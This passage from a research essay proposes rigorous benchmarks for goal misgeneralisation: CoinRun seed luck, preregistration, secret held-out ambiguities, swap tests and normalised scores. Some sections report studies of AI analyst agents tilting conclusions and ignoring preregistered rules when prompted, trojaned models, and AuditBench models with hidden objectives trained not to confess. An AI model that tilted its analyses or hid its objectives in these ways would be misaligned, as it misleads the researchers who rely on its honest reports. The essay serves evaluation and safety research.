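where $c_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two settings, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

Keshari's results give a rough value for $\sigma$. The mean of six CoinRun runs had a standard error of 0.31 on a 10-point scale, which implies a standard deviation of $0.31\times\sqrt6\approx0.76$, or 7.6 percentage points. The table shows how many points the designer gains on average from luck alone.

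| Settings tried | One run each | Five runs each | Thirty runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 14.2 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 19.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |

With this much noise, a designer who tried 13 equally good settings once each and kept the best result would expect to gain about as much as ACE's 12.57-point lead over the standard agent. Even without this search, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 10.7 points, so a lead that size would be unremarkable. With 30 runs of each agent, the standard error would be 2.0 points, and the same lead would be very strong evidence of a real difference.

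The 7.6-point figure may be too high for ACE. Keshari's agents had little training and used two network designs, which may have added to the spread. If the true standard deviation was 2 points, trying 13 settings would gain only 3.3 points. ACE has no published spread, so readers can't tell which figure is closer. There is also no evidence that the team tried 13 settings.

Testing on more levels would not reduce this kind of luck. Unlike a model that has overfitted adaptively, the lucky agent is better at CoinRun, and its score would hold up on 50,000 new levels. But the advantage will disappear if somebody trains another agent with the same settings and a new seed. Picking the best of 13 is therefore sensible for someone who only needs one good agent, but misleading when the claim is about the method.

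The simplest remedy is to choose settings with one group of seeds and report results from another. Patterson and colleagues recommend this as a starting point, although the first group may lead to the wrong choice, and the results would then understate what the best settings could achieve. They also advise trying the same number of settings for every algorithm in a comparison.

### What preregistration has achieved

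Preregistration removes most of this freedom if the plan is precise and the researchers follow it. In a registered report, which is stricter, reviewers judge the plan before the researchers have any results. A journal that accepts the plan agrees to publish the outcome whatever it is, which also removes the incentive to hide failures.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found support for the first hypothesis in 96% of ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of registered reports. The change in procedure may not explain the whole gap, because registered reports were more often replications and may have tested less likely hypotheses. Gelman and Loken describe a case without that complication, in which Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large, significant link between political attitudes and a perceptual judgement. Before publishing, they repeated the experiment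 with a fixed plan and a sample large enough that they should have detected the effect more than 99% of the time, and they found no significant link (p = 0.59).

But researchers often depart from their plans. In *Comparing Dream to Reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in a leading psychology journal. Only two followed their plans completely, and only one of the other 25 disclosed every deviation. A deviation can be an improvement, but readers need to be told about it, since few will compare a paper with its plan line by line.

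Some machine learning researchers have also tried preregistration. In 2020 and 2021, workshops at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, invited papers without results. Reviewers assessed the proposals before the researchers ran the experiments. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, proposed a short template for studies that predict outcomes from data and tried it with a small group of researchers.

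A recent paper by Keshari uses a weaker form of preregistration. Keshari first analysed one draw of levels, then wrote a plan that fixed the tests and the stopping conditions, and then analysed three draws. Keshari calls this "pre-specified" rather than "preregistered" because the first results were already known. The planned test changed one conclusion, and the paper reports the result of that test. This offers less protection than a registered report, but readers can see exactly how much protection there was.

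### When AI agents run the analysis

AI agents can now choose measures, write and debug the code, and draft the report, so trying many analyses takes little effort. In *When AI Analysts Disagree (2026)*, 150 agents separately tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data and disagreed about as much as human teams do.

An agent's instructions can tilt its conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths (2026)*, agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, and many of their reports passed a methodological review. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset (2026)* found that searching through possible analyses shifted conclusions far more than prior beliefs did. Filtering the reports with an auditor reduced the effect but did not remove it.

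A written rule may not help if the agent is free to ignore it. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research? (2026)*, researchers told a coding agent to choose, among defensible analyses, the one that best fitted the hypothesis. Conclusions in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 of 20 runs to 18. The number of conclusions that quoted a preregistered rule fell from 10 to 2. The estimates hardly changed, so the tilt was mostly in how the agent interpreted them.

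Someone who uses agents to develop a remedy should therefore publish their prompts and a log of every run, including the abandoned ones. The reports that passed review show that the finished report is not enough. Agents can also reduce the problem by running all the reasonable analyses and reporting the spread. For CoinRun, three scoring rules, two ways of choosing actions and two time limits would give 12 results per trained agent, with no new training. If a remedy comes out ahead in all 12, its lead does not depend on which of these analyses was chosen.

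### A plan does not remove what its author knows

Suppose a designer who has read about the moving coin registers a plan in which the method learns two hypotheses, the agent explores by moving mainly right, and a person chooses between two pictures. The designer then runs the experiment exactly as planned, with 30 new seeds, and reports every result. This prevents the designer from picking a lucky seed or a convenient score, but they could still have tailored every item in the plan to the ambiguity they already knew about.

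Gelman and Loken often work with public data on elections and the economy that many people have already studied, and they thought preregistering such work would be "close to meaningless". The CoinRun ambiguity has been public since 2021, so the same applies to anyone who designs a remedy for it now.

A dated plan is still somewhat useful here because it shows readers which assumptions the designer made, so they can ask where each one came from. If the plan predates the first description of an ambiguity, it also shows that the designer could not have read about that ambiguity before fixing the method. The plan can then also be used for a test on secret material.

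### What the plan should contain

A plan for a goal misgeneralisation benchmark needs some items that a psychologist's plan would not have. The middle column gives examples for CoinRun.

| Item | Example of an entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | A dated copy of all code, settings and prompts | Changing the method between runs |
| Number of hypotheses | Two, or a rule for deriving the number from unlabelled data | Adding hypotheses until one of them is the coin |
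| Assumed mix rate | A lower bound of 0.1, or a procedure for estimating it | Keeping the bound that scores best |
| Selection rule | Unlabelled validation data decide the settings and the checkpoint | Oracle selection |
| Human feedback | One choice between two images, by a person outside the team | Asking again, or asking for more |
| Primary score | Share of coins within 1,000 steps, averaged over 30 training runs | Choosing the score after seeing the results |
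| Failure | A run in which neither hypothesis is the coin counts as a failure and stays in the average | Discarding bad runs as bugs |

Some entries need more detail than the table can hold. If the team estimates the mix rate, the plan has to include the threshold, since Daniels and colleagues used oracle information to choose theirs. The entry on human feedback should include the exact question and what the person knows about the benchmark. The primary score should come with the rule for choosing actions and the baseline, because ACE's "four-fold" improvement depended on which script ACE's team subtracted as its baseline.

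The entry on failure is probably the easiest to leave vague. A run can crash, or produce a hypothesis that nobody recognises, and the team can nearly always find a technical reason to exclude it afterwards. Patterson and colleagues warn against dropping such runs or repeating them with another seed. The team should also state in the plan what overall result would lead them to conclude that the method doesn't work.

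Finally, the plan should list all earlier runs on the benchmark. For ACE, these would include the runs with half as many examples. A plan written after those runs could have prevented further selection but could not have undone any that had already happened.

### Can anyone plan exploratory engineering?

Engineers may object that nobody can write such a plan for a method that doesn't exist yet. Designers find out what works by trying things, and often discover the important question along the way. Gelman and Loken likewise say they could never have formulated the most important hypotheses in their own research ahead of time.

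The objection is right about development, which a plan doesn't have to cover. Patterson and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, which show that something is possible, from studies that test a claim about an algorithm. A team that gets an agent to turn back for a coin once has a demonstration, which it can publish without a plan. The team needs a plan when it claims that the method reliably produces such agents. Simmons and colleagues respond similarly to the worry about exploratory research. They say researchers should either report the work as exploratory or then exactly repeat the design and analysis that worked.

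Repeating the last stage of ACE's training 30 times would have taken only 3 million time steps, or 1.5% of the standard agent's training, plus the compute needed to explore and fit the hypotheses again. This would have put a margin of error on the 71.70%, though it would not have shown how much the result depended on the original agent. For large language models, 30 repetitions may take too much compute, in which case the team can do fewer runs and make a weaker claim.

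Testing the method on another environment does not replace an exact repetition if the team makes new choices there. Simmons and colleagues call such conceptual replications a misleading remedy because researchers can take different liberties each time, as Simmons's team did in two experiments with songs. Similarly, a team could succeed on two benchmarks by adapting its choices to each, using two hypotheses and one score on CoinRun, then four hypotheses and another score on the second maze.

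Designers cannot always keep every setting the same across games, since exploring by moving mainly right would not work in a maze. The plan can instead fix a rule, such as having the agent explore at random until it has visited a given share of the positions it can reach. The designers can apply that rule to a game they have never seen. If they have to change it, they can record the change and the reason before they look at the score.

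## How would a test with held-out ambiguities work?

A designer can write rules for a game they have never seen only if someone else supplies the game. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) proposed a general form of this test, in which researchers score learning methods on many environments drawn at random from a distribution, because a score on one familiar environment may mostly reflect what the designers know about it.

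### Environment overfitting

Environment overfitting, as Whiteson and colleagues call it, occurs when a learning algorithm suits its test environment so closely that it does badly in other environments its designers intended it for. In the extreme case, an algorithm for Mountain Car could start with the best policy built in and outscore every algorithm that has to learn one. Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this because designers usually have the simulator and can try settings on it until little about the test remains uncertain.

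Whiteson and colleagues assume that the designer is self-interested and wants the best score even if the method doesn't generalise. They think most bias is unintentional, but if even a self-interested designer can't exploit a test, honest designers no longer have to worry about their own biases.

They also distinguish overfitting from fitting, which means specialising a method for its intended environments and is always desirable. By this definition, a remedy that works only in platform games isn't overfitted if its designers claim only that it works in platform games.

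Their proposal comes in three versions.

- **Open.** Designers know the distribution and can practise on as many samples from it as they like. The test uses new samples.
- **Secret.** Designers get a fixed set of practice environments but don't know the distribution behind them. A neutral third party has to run the test.
- **Meta-generalised.** Designers know a range of possible distributions. Each round of the test picks one of them and draws several environments from it. This needs no secrecy, but it may need too many trials to be practical.

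The version with a secret generator suits goal misgeneralisation best. If the generator were open, designers could find out which kinds of goals compete, and a hint of a few words can be enough to decide between two goals.

An experiment by Whiteson and colleagues shows what testing on a single benchmark can miss. Tile coding, a standard way of simplifying what an agent observes, divides the range of each measurement into tiles, which requires knowing the range in advance. The researchers built an adaptive version that works out the ranges as it runs. They compared it with a "cheater" that received the true ranges and a baseline that used one range wide enough for every environment. For each of three classic tasks, they tried 3,024 configurations of each version on 25 random variations of the task, then tested the best configuration of each on 100 others. The adaptive version clearly beat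 the baseline and roughly matched the cheater.

In a single environment, the designer could have looked up the ranges, and the ability to adapt would have given no advantage. (Whiteson and colleagues say they designed the comparison to favour the adaptive version.) CoinRun has the same limitation, because a remedy that discovers the competing goals by itself may score no higher than one whose designer built them in.

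### A protocol

Nobody appears to have run a goal misgeneralisation test with held-out ambiguities. A custodian with no stake in any of the methods could build the ambiguities and keep them secret.

1. **Build.** The custodian writes a set of tasks. Each has training levels that fit several goals equally well and test levels on which the goals conflict. The custodian trains a ceiling agent for each goal to check that the goal is attainable, then publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, which would no longer match if anyone changed them.
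2. **Announce the format.** Designers learn what an agent will see, which actions it can take, how much training it gets and what it may ask about the intended goal. They can practise on ambiguities from earlier rounds.
3. **Freeze.** Designers hand over all code, settings, prompts and trained models, together with a preregistered plan.
4. **Run.** The custodian trains and tests every method without an internet connection. Designers can't step in, and a crash counts as a failure.
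5. **Answer.** If a method asks about the intended goal, the custodian replies from a script written in advance.
6. **Publish and retire.** The custodian releases the ambiguities, the code and every result, including the failures. The ambiguities then become practice material.

The organisers of a NeurIPS 2020 competition did the freezing and running on a large scale. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes how they added four secret games to the 16 public ones in ProcGen. Competitors submitted training code instead of trained agents. For the generalisation track, the organisers trained an agent on 200 levels of each game for 8 million time steps, then tested it on 1,000 levels. In total, they evaluated 4,805 submissions and produced more than 172,000 trained checkpoints. On a scale where 1 is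 roughly the maximum, the winning team scored 0.61 for generalisation and the organisers' baseline scored 0.20.

A custodian should score agents on the average of their trials. The competition used the best of three, which rewards luck. A custodian should also avoid reusing secret games between rounds. One secret game counted for half the score in the first round and appeared again in the second, so competitors could have learned something about it from their earlier scores. The competition is a precedent only for the procedure, because it tested whether agents could learn new games, not which of two goals they would pursue.

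### How much should be new?

A test can withhold more or less from the designers. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| What is new | Example | What the designers still know |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | More CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins | Both goals, and what will change |
| Pair of goals | CoinRun levels in which the coin always lies beside a crate, until the test separates them | The game, and that two goals compete |
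| Environment | A warehouse game that the custodian has just written | That two goals compete |
| Number of goals | A new game in which between one and five goals fit the training levels | Only the format |

The custodian should report a separate score for each row, because a drop from one row to the next suggests what a method was relying on. For example, a method that always learns two hypotheses could do well in the warehouse game but fail when four goals fit the training levels. The custodian should also compare each score with the ceiling agent's, because a drop could also mean that the new games are harder.

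The last row should include some tasks with only one goal. A diversification method that requires disagreement could do harm on those tasks, and a benchmark in which every task is ambiguous would never reveal it. Even a benchmark's designers can be wrong about the number of goals, as the permeable wall in CoinRun showed.

### The swap test

A method with a fixed preference for objects over positions would do well on any set of ambiguities in which the intended goal is an object. To catch this, the custodian can test each pair of goals both ways, making each goal the intended one in half the trials. The training levels and rewards are the same in both halves, and only the scoring and the custodian's answers about the intended goal differ.

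Let $a$ be the probability that the trained agent pursues goal A, and $b$ the probability that it pursues goal B. If the method receives no information about which goal is intended, $a$ and $b$ are the same in both halves, and its average pass rate is

$$\frac{a+b}{2}\ \le\ \frac12,$$

provided that no agent can satisfy both goals at once. An agent that always goes for the object passes half the trials and fails the other half, however strong its preference is. A method can score above 50% in the long run only by using what the custodian told it about the intended goal.

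The custodian therefore has to decide how much to reveal about the intended goal, and has to reveal the same amount to every method. This could be a single choice between two pictures, as in the ACE experiment, or one sentence describing the goal. ACE would have a good chance of passing the swap test on CoinRun, since the overseer could have picked the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin, but the published scores cover only the coin.

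A stricter rule counts a pair as passed only if the method succeeds in both directions. A method with a fixed preference then scores zero, and one that guesses the intended goal at random scores 25%.

An agent should not be able to pass by satisfying both goals in a pair. In a version of CoinRun where touching the coin doesn't end the level, an agent could collect the coin and then run to the wall, achieving both goals without knowing which one was intended. This may be sensible behaviour, but it would not show whether the method can follow an instruction. The custodian can prevent it by ending the level as soon as the agent achieves either goal.

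Some pairs can't reasonably be swapped. In measurement tampering, the rival to "make things go well" is "make the sensors report that things went well", and hardly anyone would want an AI system to pursue that. Swapping these goals would unfairly penalise a method that starts with a good idea of what people usually want. The swap test therefore suits pairs in which somebody could sensibly want either goal, such as collecting coins and reaching the end of the level. The custodian can report the other pairs separately and warn that a fixed preference might explain a high score on them.

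### How many ambiguities?

One more success on CoinRun adds little, because CoinRun is only one draw from all possible ambiguities. Suppose the custodian draws $n$ ambiguities independently and the method has the same unknown probability $p$ of failing on each draw. The chance that it passes all of them is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

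$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Ambiguities passed, with no failures | Failure rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A method that passes 20 out of 20 could therefore still fail on one new ambiguity in seven. Showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 ambiguities if the method passes them all, 93 if it fails once, and 124 if it fails twice.

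Even a good method, with a true failure rate of 2%, has only a 30% chance of passing 59 ambiguities in a row. The custodian should therefore choose the number of ambiguities and the number of permitted failures before the test. Adding ambiguities after a failure until the figures look better would repeat one of the liberties that Simmons and colleagues simulated.

A custodian who can do 59 training runs should use a different ambiguity for each. Running ten ambiguities about six times each would give a better estimate of how much chance affects training, but would cover far fewer kinds of conflict. If the custodian runs every pair in both directions, each pair still counts as one draw, because its two versions share the same training levels.

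All these figures assume independent draws. A custodian who writes one template, "an object against a position", and fills it with 59 different objects has something closer to one ambiguity than to 59. For families of $m$ related ambiguities whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, a common approximation for the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If 60 ambiguities fall into 12 families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, they are equivalent to 20 independent ambiguities. A perfect score would then be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%, compared with 5% if all 60 were independent.

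*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of small games without instructions and a practical check for near-duplicates among them. The developers tested whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, they regarded the games as probably too similar. A custodian could apply the same check to pairs of ambiguities.

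### Tests that kept the answer secret

Researchers have run tests with secret answers on related problems. Several involve trojans, which are faults planted in a trained network so that a particular trigger makes it misbehave. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest to find four secret trojans in an image classifier. Competitors knew which wrong label each trigger produced, such as "lawn mower", and that each trigger was a natural feature of a picture, but not which feature.

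| Secret trigger | Correct guesses out of five entries |
|---|---|
| Spoon | 5 |
| Carrot | 3 |
| Chair | 4 |
| Potted plant | 3 |

Two entries found all four trojans. This is encouraging for methods that look for unknown faults, but it probably helped that competitors were told the type of trigger. In tests with known trojans, people found it much harder to identify triggers based on a visual style, such as a jaguar pattern. Competitors might have done much worse if the secret triggers had been styles. The rules also let them find the trojans by any means, so the results show what a team with a tool can do. A frozen method alone may do less.

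A 2025 competition with data from the European Space Agency used a similar design, with triggers hidden in 45 forecasting models. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), participants knew the size of the trigger and the basic behaviour it caused. Forty-five is a reasonably large sample, but all the triggers were of one type, which was announced to participants.

Blind audits come closer to goal misgeneralisation, because the auditors look for a goal or habit that a model has acquired. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Sheshadri and colleagues note that people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the exercise.

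They therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. The researchers refined their tools on 12 of the models, which covered six of the behaviours, and tested them on the other eight behaviours only in the main evaluation. But the average scores include all 14, and separate averages for the six and the eight would have shown better how well the tools generalise.

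*AuditBench* also shows that results depend heavily on how the custodian builds the test. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. The difference came from how the researchers trained the behaviours into the models and taught the models not to confess. A custodian who used only one training recipe could make a tool look strong or nearly useless, depending on the recipe. The 896 attempts per tool are also far from independent, since they involve only 14 behaviours and, in the main results, one base model.

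Research on adversarial attacks, small changes to a picture designed to fool a classifier, offers direct evidence that preparing for a known test can harm performance on unknown ones. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) define an unforeseen attack as one the designer of the defence doesn't know about. They trained classifiers against a standard attack that can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, then tested them on that attack and six others, including artificial fog and snow. A classifier scores 100 on an attack if it does as well as the best classifiers trained against that attack.

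| Pixel change allowed in training | Score on the known attack | Average score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against the known attack also helped with the others, up to a point. Between a change of 4 and a change of 16, the score on the known attack rose by 17 points while the average on the others fell by almost 5. Somebody who saw only the first score would have chosen the wrong classifier. Kang and colleagues published their attacks and asked other researchers not to train on them, so the test now depends on researchers following that request.

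### What the ARC tests show about secrecy

The ARC Prize Foundation has more experience with private test sets than most benchmark developers. Its ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles and games that people can solve without special knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for its competition. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers report top scores only for the semi-private and private sets of ARC-AGI-2, to reduce the risk of overfitting and leaked test material.

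A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), found that scores dropped by 10–20% from public to private sets, though only 13 of 66 papers reported both. The drop can be smaller. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that its designers tuned on the public tasks. It scored 76.11% on those and 72.9% on the semi-private ones.

The gap can be much larger when the secret tasks are less like the public ones. Before the release of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hired researchers to write software that would help language models play three of its games. It then tried the software on games the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with one of the programs and 0% without it. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the program. The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games different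 from the public ones, and a custodian of ambiguities should do the same.

Models can pass secret tests. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% on the semi-private games when the testing software preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard software and the same reasoning effort, it scored 62.7%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a similar gap for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% and 70.3%. Because the software can change scores this much even when the games stay secret, a custodian also has to specify the software around a model and, ideally, report results for more than one version of that software.

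The agent in these games isn't told the goal, but each game has only one, and completing a level confirms that the agent has found it. A goal misgeneralisation test gives no such confirmation. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that current models can work out an unfamiliar game's goal when they get feedback, but not what they would do without it.

### Who chooses the ambiguities?

A custodian only replaces the designers' choices with somebody else's, since a "random sample" of ambiguities is a sample of what the custodian thought of. A perfect score on 59 ambiguities therefore supports a claim only about ambiguities that this custodian would write, and extending the claim to others takes further argument.

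Secrecy still helps, because designers no longer know the test in detail. Whiteson and colleagues point out that the secret version can work without a written-down distribution, as long as somebody can produce environments for practice and testing. Several people can also share the job of choosing the ambiguities. Five teams could each write 12 ambiguities without seeing the others' work, and designers could practise on earlier ambiguities from only three of the teams. If a method did much worse on the other two teams' ambiguities, it would have learned the habits of the first three. This applies the main idea of the meta-generalised version with fewer resources.

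Researchers also tend to keep the examples in which agents fail. Shah and colleagues wanted the agent in one of their grid worlds to become attached to collecting shields, but it learned to run away from the monsters instead, so they made the monsters faster. This is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but a test built this way would favour any method that reverses an ordinary agent's preference, as VQA-CP favoured inverted guesses.

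The swap test removes most of the need for such tuning because, whichever goal an ordinary agent prefers, the other is intended in half the trials, so the agent fails often enough. The custodian can then select ambiguities by three criteria that don't depend on what an ordinary agent does: the training levels must fit all the goals, a ceiling agent must be able to achieve each goal, and people who read a description of the intended goal must agree on what counts as success. ARC Prize similarly keeps only games that at least two out of ten people solved completely at the first attempt.

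None of this gives the rate of goal misgeneralisation in real systems. To estimate that rate, someone would have to sample real training sets and look for ambiguities, including those that caused no trouble.

### Secrecy, reproducibility and cost

If other researchers can't see a test, they can't check results on it or use it in their own experiments. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) used the public tasks because the semi-private service isn't open to experiments with arbitrary local systems. It also chose its settings on the same 400 tasks it used for its comparisons, and it acknowledges both limitations.

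Publishing each set of ambiguities after a single use solves the first problem, because anyone can then rerun the frozen code, compare the files with the fingerprint and look for mistakes in the scoring. But as Whiteson and colleagues foresaw, methods tested in different years will have faced different sets. The custodian can make their scores easier to compare by keeping the frozen code and running a few old methods on every new set. If last year's best method drops from 80% to 60%, the new set is probably harder, and readers can judge this year's methods accordingly.

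Training on small games need not take much compute. Entrants in the ProcGen competition had up to two hours on one graphics processor to train for 8 million steps. At that rate, testing one method on 59 pairs in both directions would take at most 236 processor-hours. Training for 200 million steps, as the original CoinRun agent did, would raise the total to about 5,900 processor-hours. Methods that use a language model can cost more to test, even without training. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 to run GPT-6 Astra on 55 games with the standard software, or roughly $475 per game.

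Writing the ambiguities may cost more than running them. The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio to build ARC-AGI-3, and ten people tried each game. A custodian could save money by building ten games with six ambiguities each, but the effective number of draws would be lower. Retiring every set after one use also means paying for a new one each time, though an annual competition would spread the cost over many entrants.

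### Models that have read about every published ambiguity

If a method includes a language model, freezing the code doesn't remove what the model has already learned from its training data. The ARC-AGI-3 developers saw this when they tested Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. Yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the benchmark's usual colours for those numbers. Its training data had evidently included a lot of ARC material.

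Removing a game's name is not enough to make it a held-out test. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games in tests that left out the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers. The paper warns that a model could still recognise a game from how it looks or responds, and treats the result as evidence about the public games only.

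The same danger applies to CoinRun and every other published ambiguity, so the custodian should write new ones after every model in the submitted methods has finished training. They should also avoid drafting them with a commercial AI service, which would give another company a copy. Testing a model through its developer's servers carries a similar risk, which is why ARC Prize keeps its fully private games separate from the semi-private ones. Running everything on the custodian's own machines is safer, but it excludes models whose developers won't hand them over. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows that strong systems can still run under this restriction. An entry based on an open model, running without internet access on a single graphics processor for nine hours, scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3.

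Once a few hundred retired ambiguities are public, developers could have a model generate a million similar ones and train on all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, perhaps unintentionally. It tries to discount gains from such preparation on its official leaderboard because it wants to measure general intelligence. A remedy for goal misgeneralisation has a more practical purpose. If training on a million ambiguities lets a method handle new ones from custodians whose work was not used in training, the method is useful and has not merely been overfitted to the test. The custodians have to make sure that the new ambiguities really are different from the million.

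## What result should count as solved?

A custodian who holds secret ambiguities still needs a rule for deciding whether a method has passed. Nobody seems to have published one for goal misgeneralisation, so the standard below is a proposal. It combines a score, a set of controls, a record of what information the method received, and a claim limited to what was tested. Reviewers could apply most of it to a paper on CoinRun without waiting for a custodian.

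### A score with two fixed points

Raw percentages are hard to judge in CoinRun, because they include accidental successes and the highest attainable score is unknown. Let $s$ be the method's score, $p$ the score of an agent that follows the proxy goal, and $c$ the score of a ceiling agent. The normalised score is

$$N=\frac{s-p}{c-p}.$$

The score is 0 for an agent that does no better than the proxy-follower and 1 for an agent that matches the ceiling. The proxy-follower here is the script that always moves right. Armstrong and colleagues report no ceiling agent, so the table shows results for two possible ceiling values.

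| Agent | Raw score | Normalised, ceiling 100% | Normalised, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 8% | 11% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 22% | 29% |
| ACE agent | 71.70% | 36% | 47% |

ACE therefore covered between a third and a half of the distance, unless the ceiling is well below 90%.

The normalised score also depends on the choice of proxy-follower. With the standard agent as the proxy-follower, ACE's score falls to 31% or 41%, because the standard agent avoids monsters better than the script and so bumps into more coins. The best choice would be an agent trained on the test levels with a reward for reaching the right end, since it would also have any skill gained by training on those levels. The script needs no training and anyone can rerun it, so a paper might as well report scores using both.

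The ceiling should be an average over several agents. Keshari's CoinRun results suggested a spread of about 7.6 points between training runs. If the true ceiling were 90%, a single ceiling agent scoring 7.6 points too high or too low would put ACE at 38% or 60%. The formula is also unreliable when $c$ and $p$ are close, because small errors then change the result a lot. A custodian should discard such ambiguities before the test, as they hardly separate the goals.

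A reasonable pass mark is 80%, applied to each training run separately. An average of 80% could come from four perfect runs and a fifth that ignored the intended goal completely. A mark of 100% would be too strict, because a remedy that never sees the true reward will often produce an agent slightly clumsier than the ceiling agent. The exact figure is a judgement, and researchers should fix it before the test. ACE's published run would pass only if the ceiling were below about 76%.

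### The worst case and the spread

Suppose two methods are each tested on ten ambiguities. The first has a normalised score of 85% on all ten, while the second scores 100% on eight and 25% on two. Their averages are identical, but the second method has failed twice, and anyone who uses it on a single new task gets one result, not the average. The two failures may also be related. If the intended goal was a place in both and an object in the other eight, the method has probably learned to prefer objects.

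A paper should therefore report the score for every ambiguity, the lowest of these scores and their standard deviation, which is 0 for the even method and 30 points for the uneven one. In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use statistical models that divide the variation in benchmark results among its sources and estimate each item's difficulty. A similar model could separate the variation between ambiguities from the variation between training runs.

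The lowest score tends to drop by chance as the number of ambiguities grows. If a method's true score were 85% on every ambiguity and chance added a standard deviation of 10 points, the lowest of ten results would be about 70% on average, and the lowest of sixty about 62%. Researchers can rerun the worst ambiguity with new seeds to check whether the method really struggles there, but the original run should still count towards the number of failures.

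Averages can also hide failures within one ambiguity. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese at 122 different positions in one maze, kept the agent's starting point fixed, and mapped its reward for each position. Agents trained with more advanced methods succeeded at a larger share of positions. Such a map shows whether an agent seeks cheese everywhere or only near the corner where the cheese usually lay. However, they mapped only one of the eight agents they trained per setting.

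### Five controls

A high normalised score can still have an uninteresting cause. Each control in the table excludes one.

| Control | In CoinRun | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure to test levels | Train the comparison agent for as long on the same levels | The method gained from familiarity with the test |
| A deliberately tailored trivial method | Write a script that runs to the wall and turns back | A simple trick is enough to pass |
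| Wrong assumptions, supplied on purpose | Set the wrong mix rate or number of hypotheses | The designers supplied the right setting |
| The other goal as the intended one | Ask for an agent that reaches the right end | The method has a fixed preference for objects |
| Unchanged performance on training-like data | Return the same agent to levels with the coin at the right end | The method merely reverses the usual behaviour |

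Papers on diversification show why methods should be compared with equal exposure to test data. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with three older training methods on data in which the misleading cue always matched the label. They call the comparison naïve because the older methods were designed for weaker correlations and, unlike DivDis, did not use unlabelled test data, so they were "expected to fail". The comparison shows that the problem is hard without such data, but not that DivDis uses the data better than a simpler method would.

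Researchers should design the trivial method by trying as hard to exploit the benchmark as a cynical competitor would. If the trivial method passes, the benchmark can't support any claim until somebody repairs it. If the trivial method gets halfway to a passing score, a remedy has to beat it by a clear margin.

Giving a method wrong assumptions tests how much it depends on them, and a lower score is not necessarily a failure. Daniels and colleagues in effect ran this test when they varied the mix rate, as did Benoit and colleagues. ACE with an assumed lower bound of 0.5 beat its rivals wherever the true rate was at least 0.5, but did poorly below that. The designers supply this assumption, so it should be counted as part of the information the method was given. A method that estimates the setting itself should be given unlabelled data from outside the range its designers expected.

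The swap test is a control in which the other goal becomes the intended one. This also swaps the roles of the two reference agents, so each direction needs its own normalised score. A method that receives the true reward on levels where the goals conflict should pass easily, because the reward identifies the intended goal.

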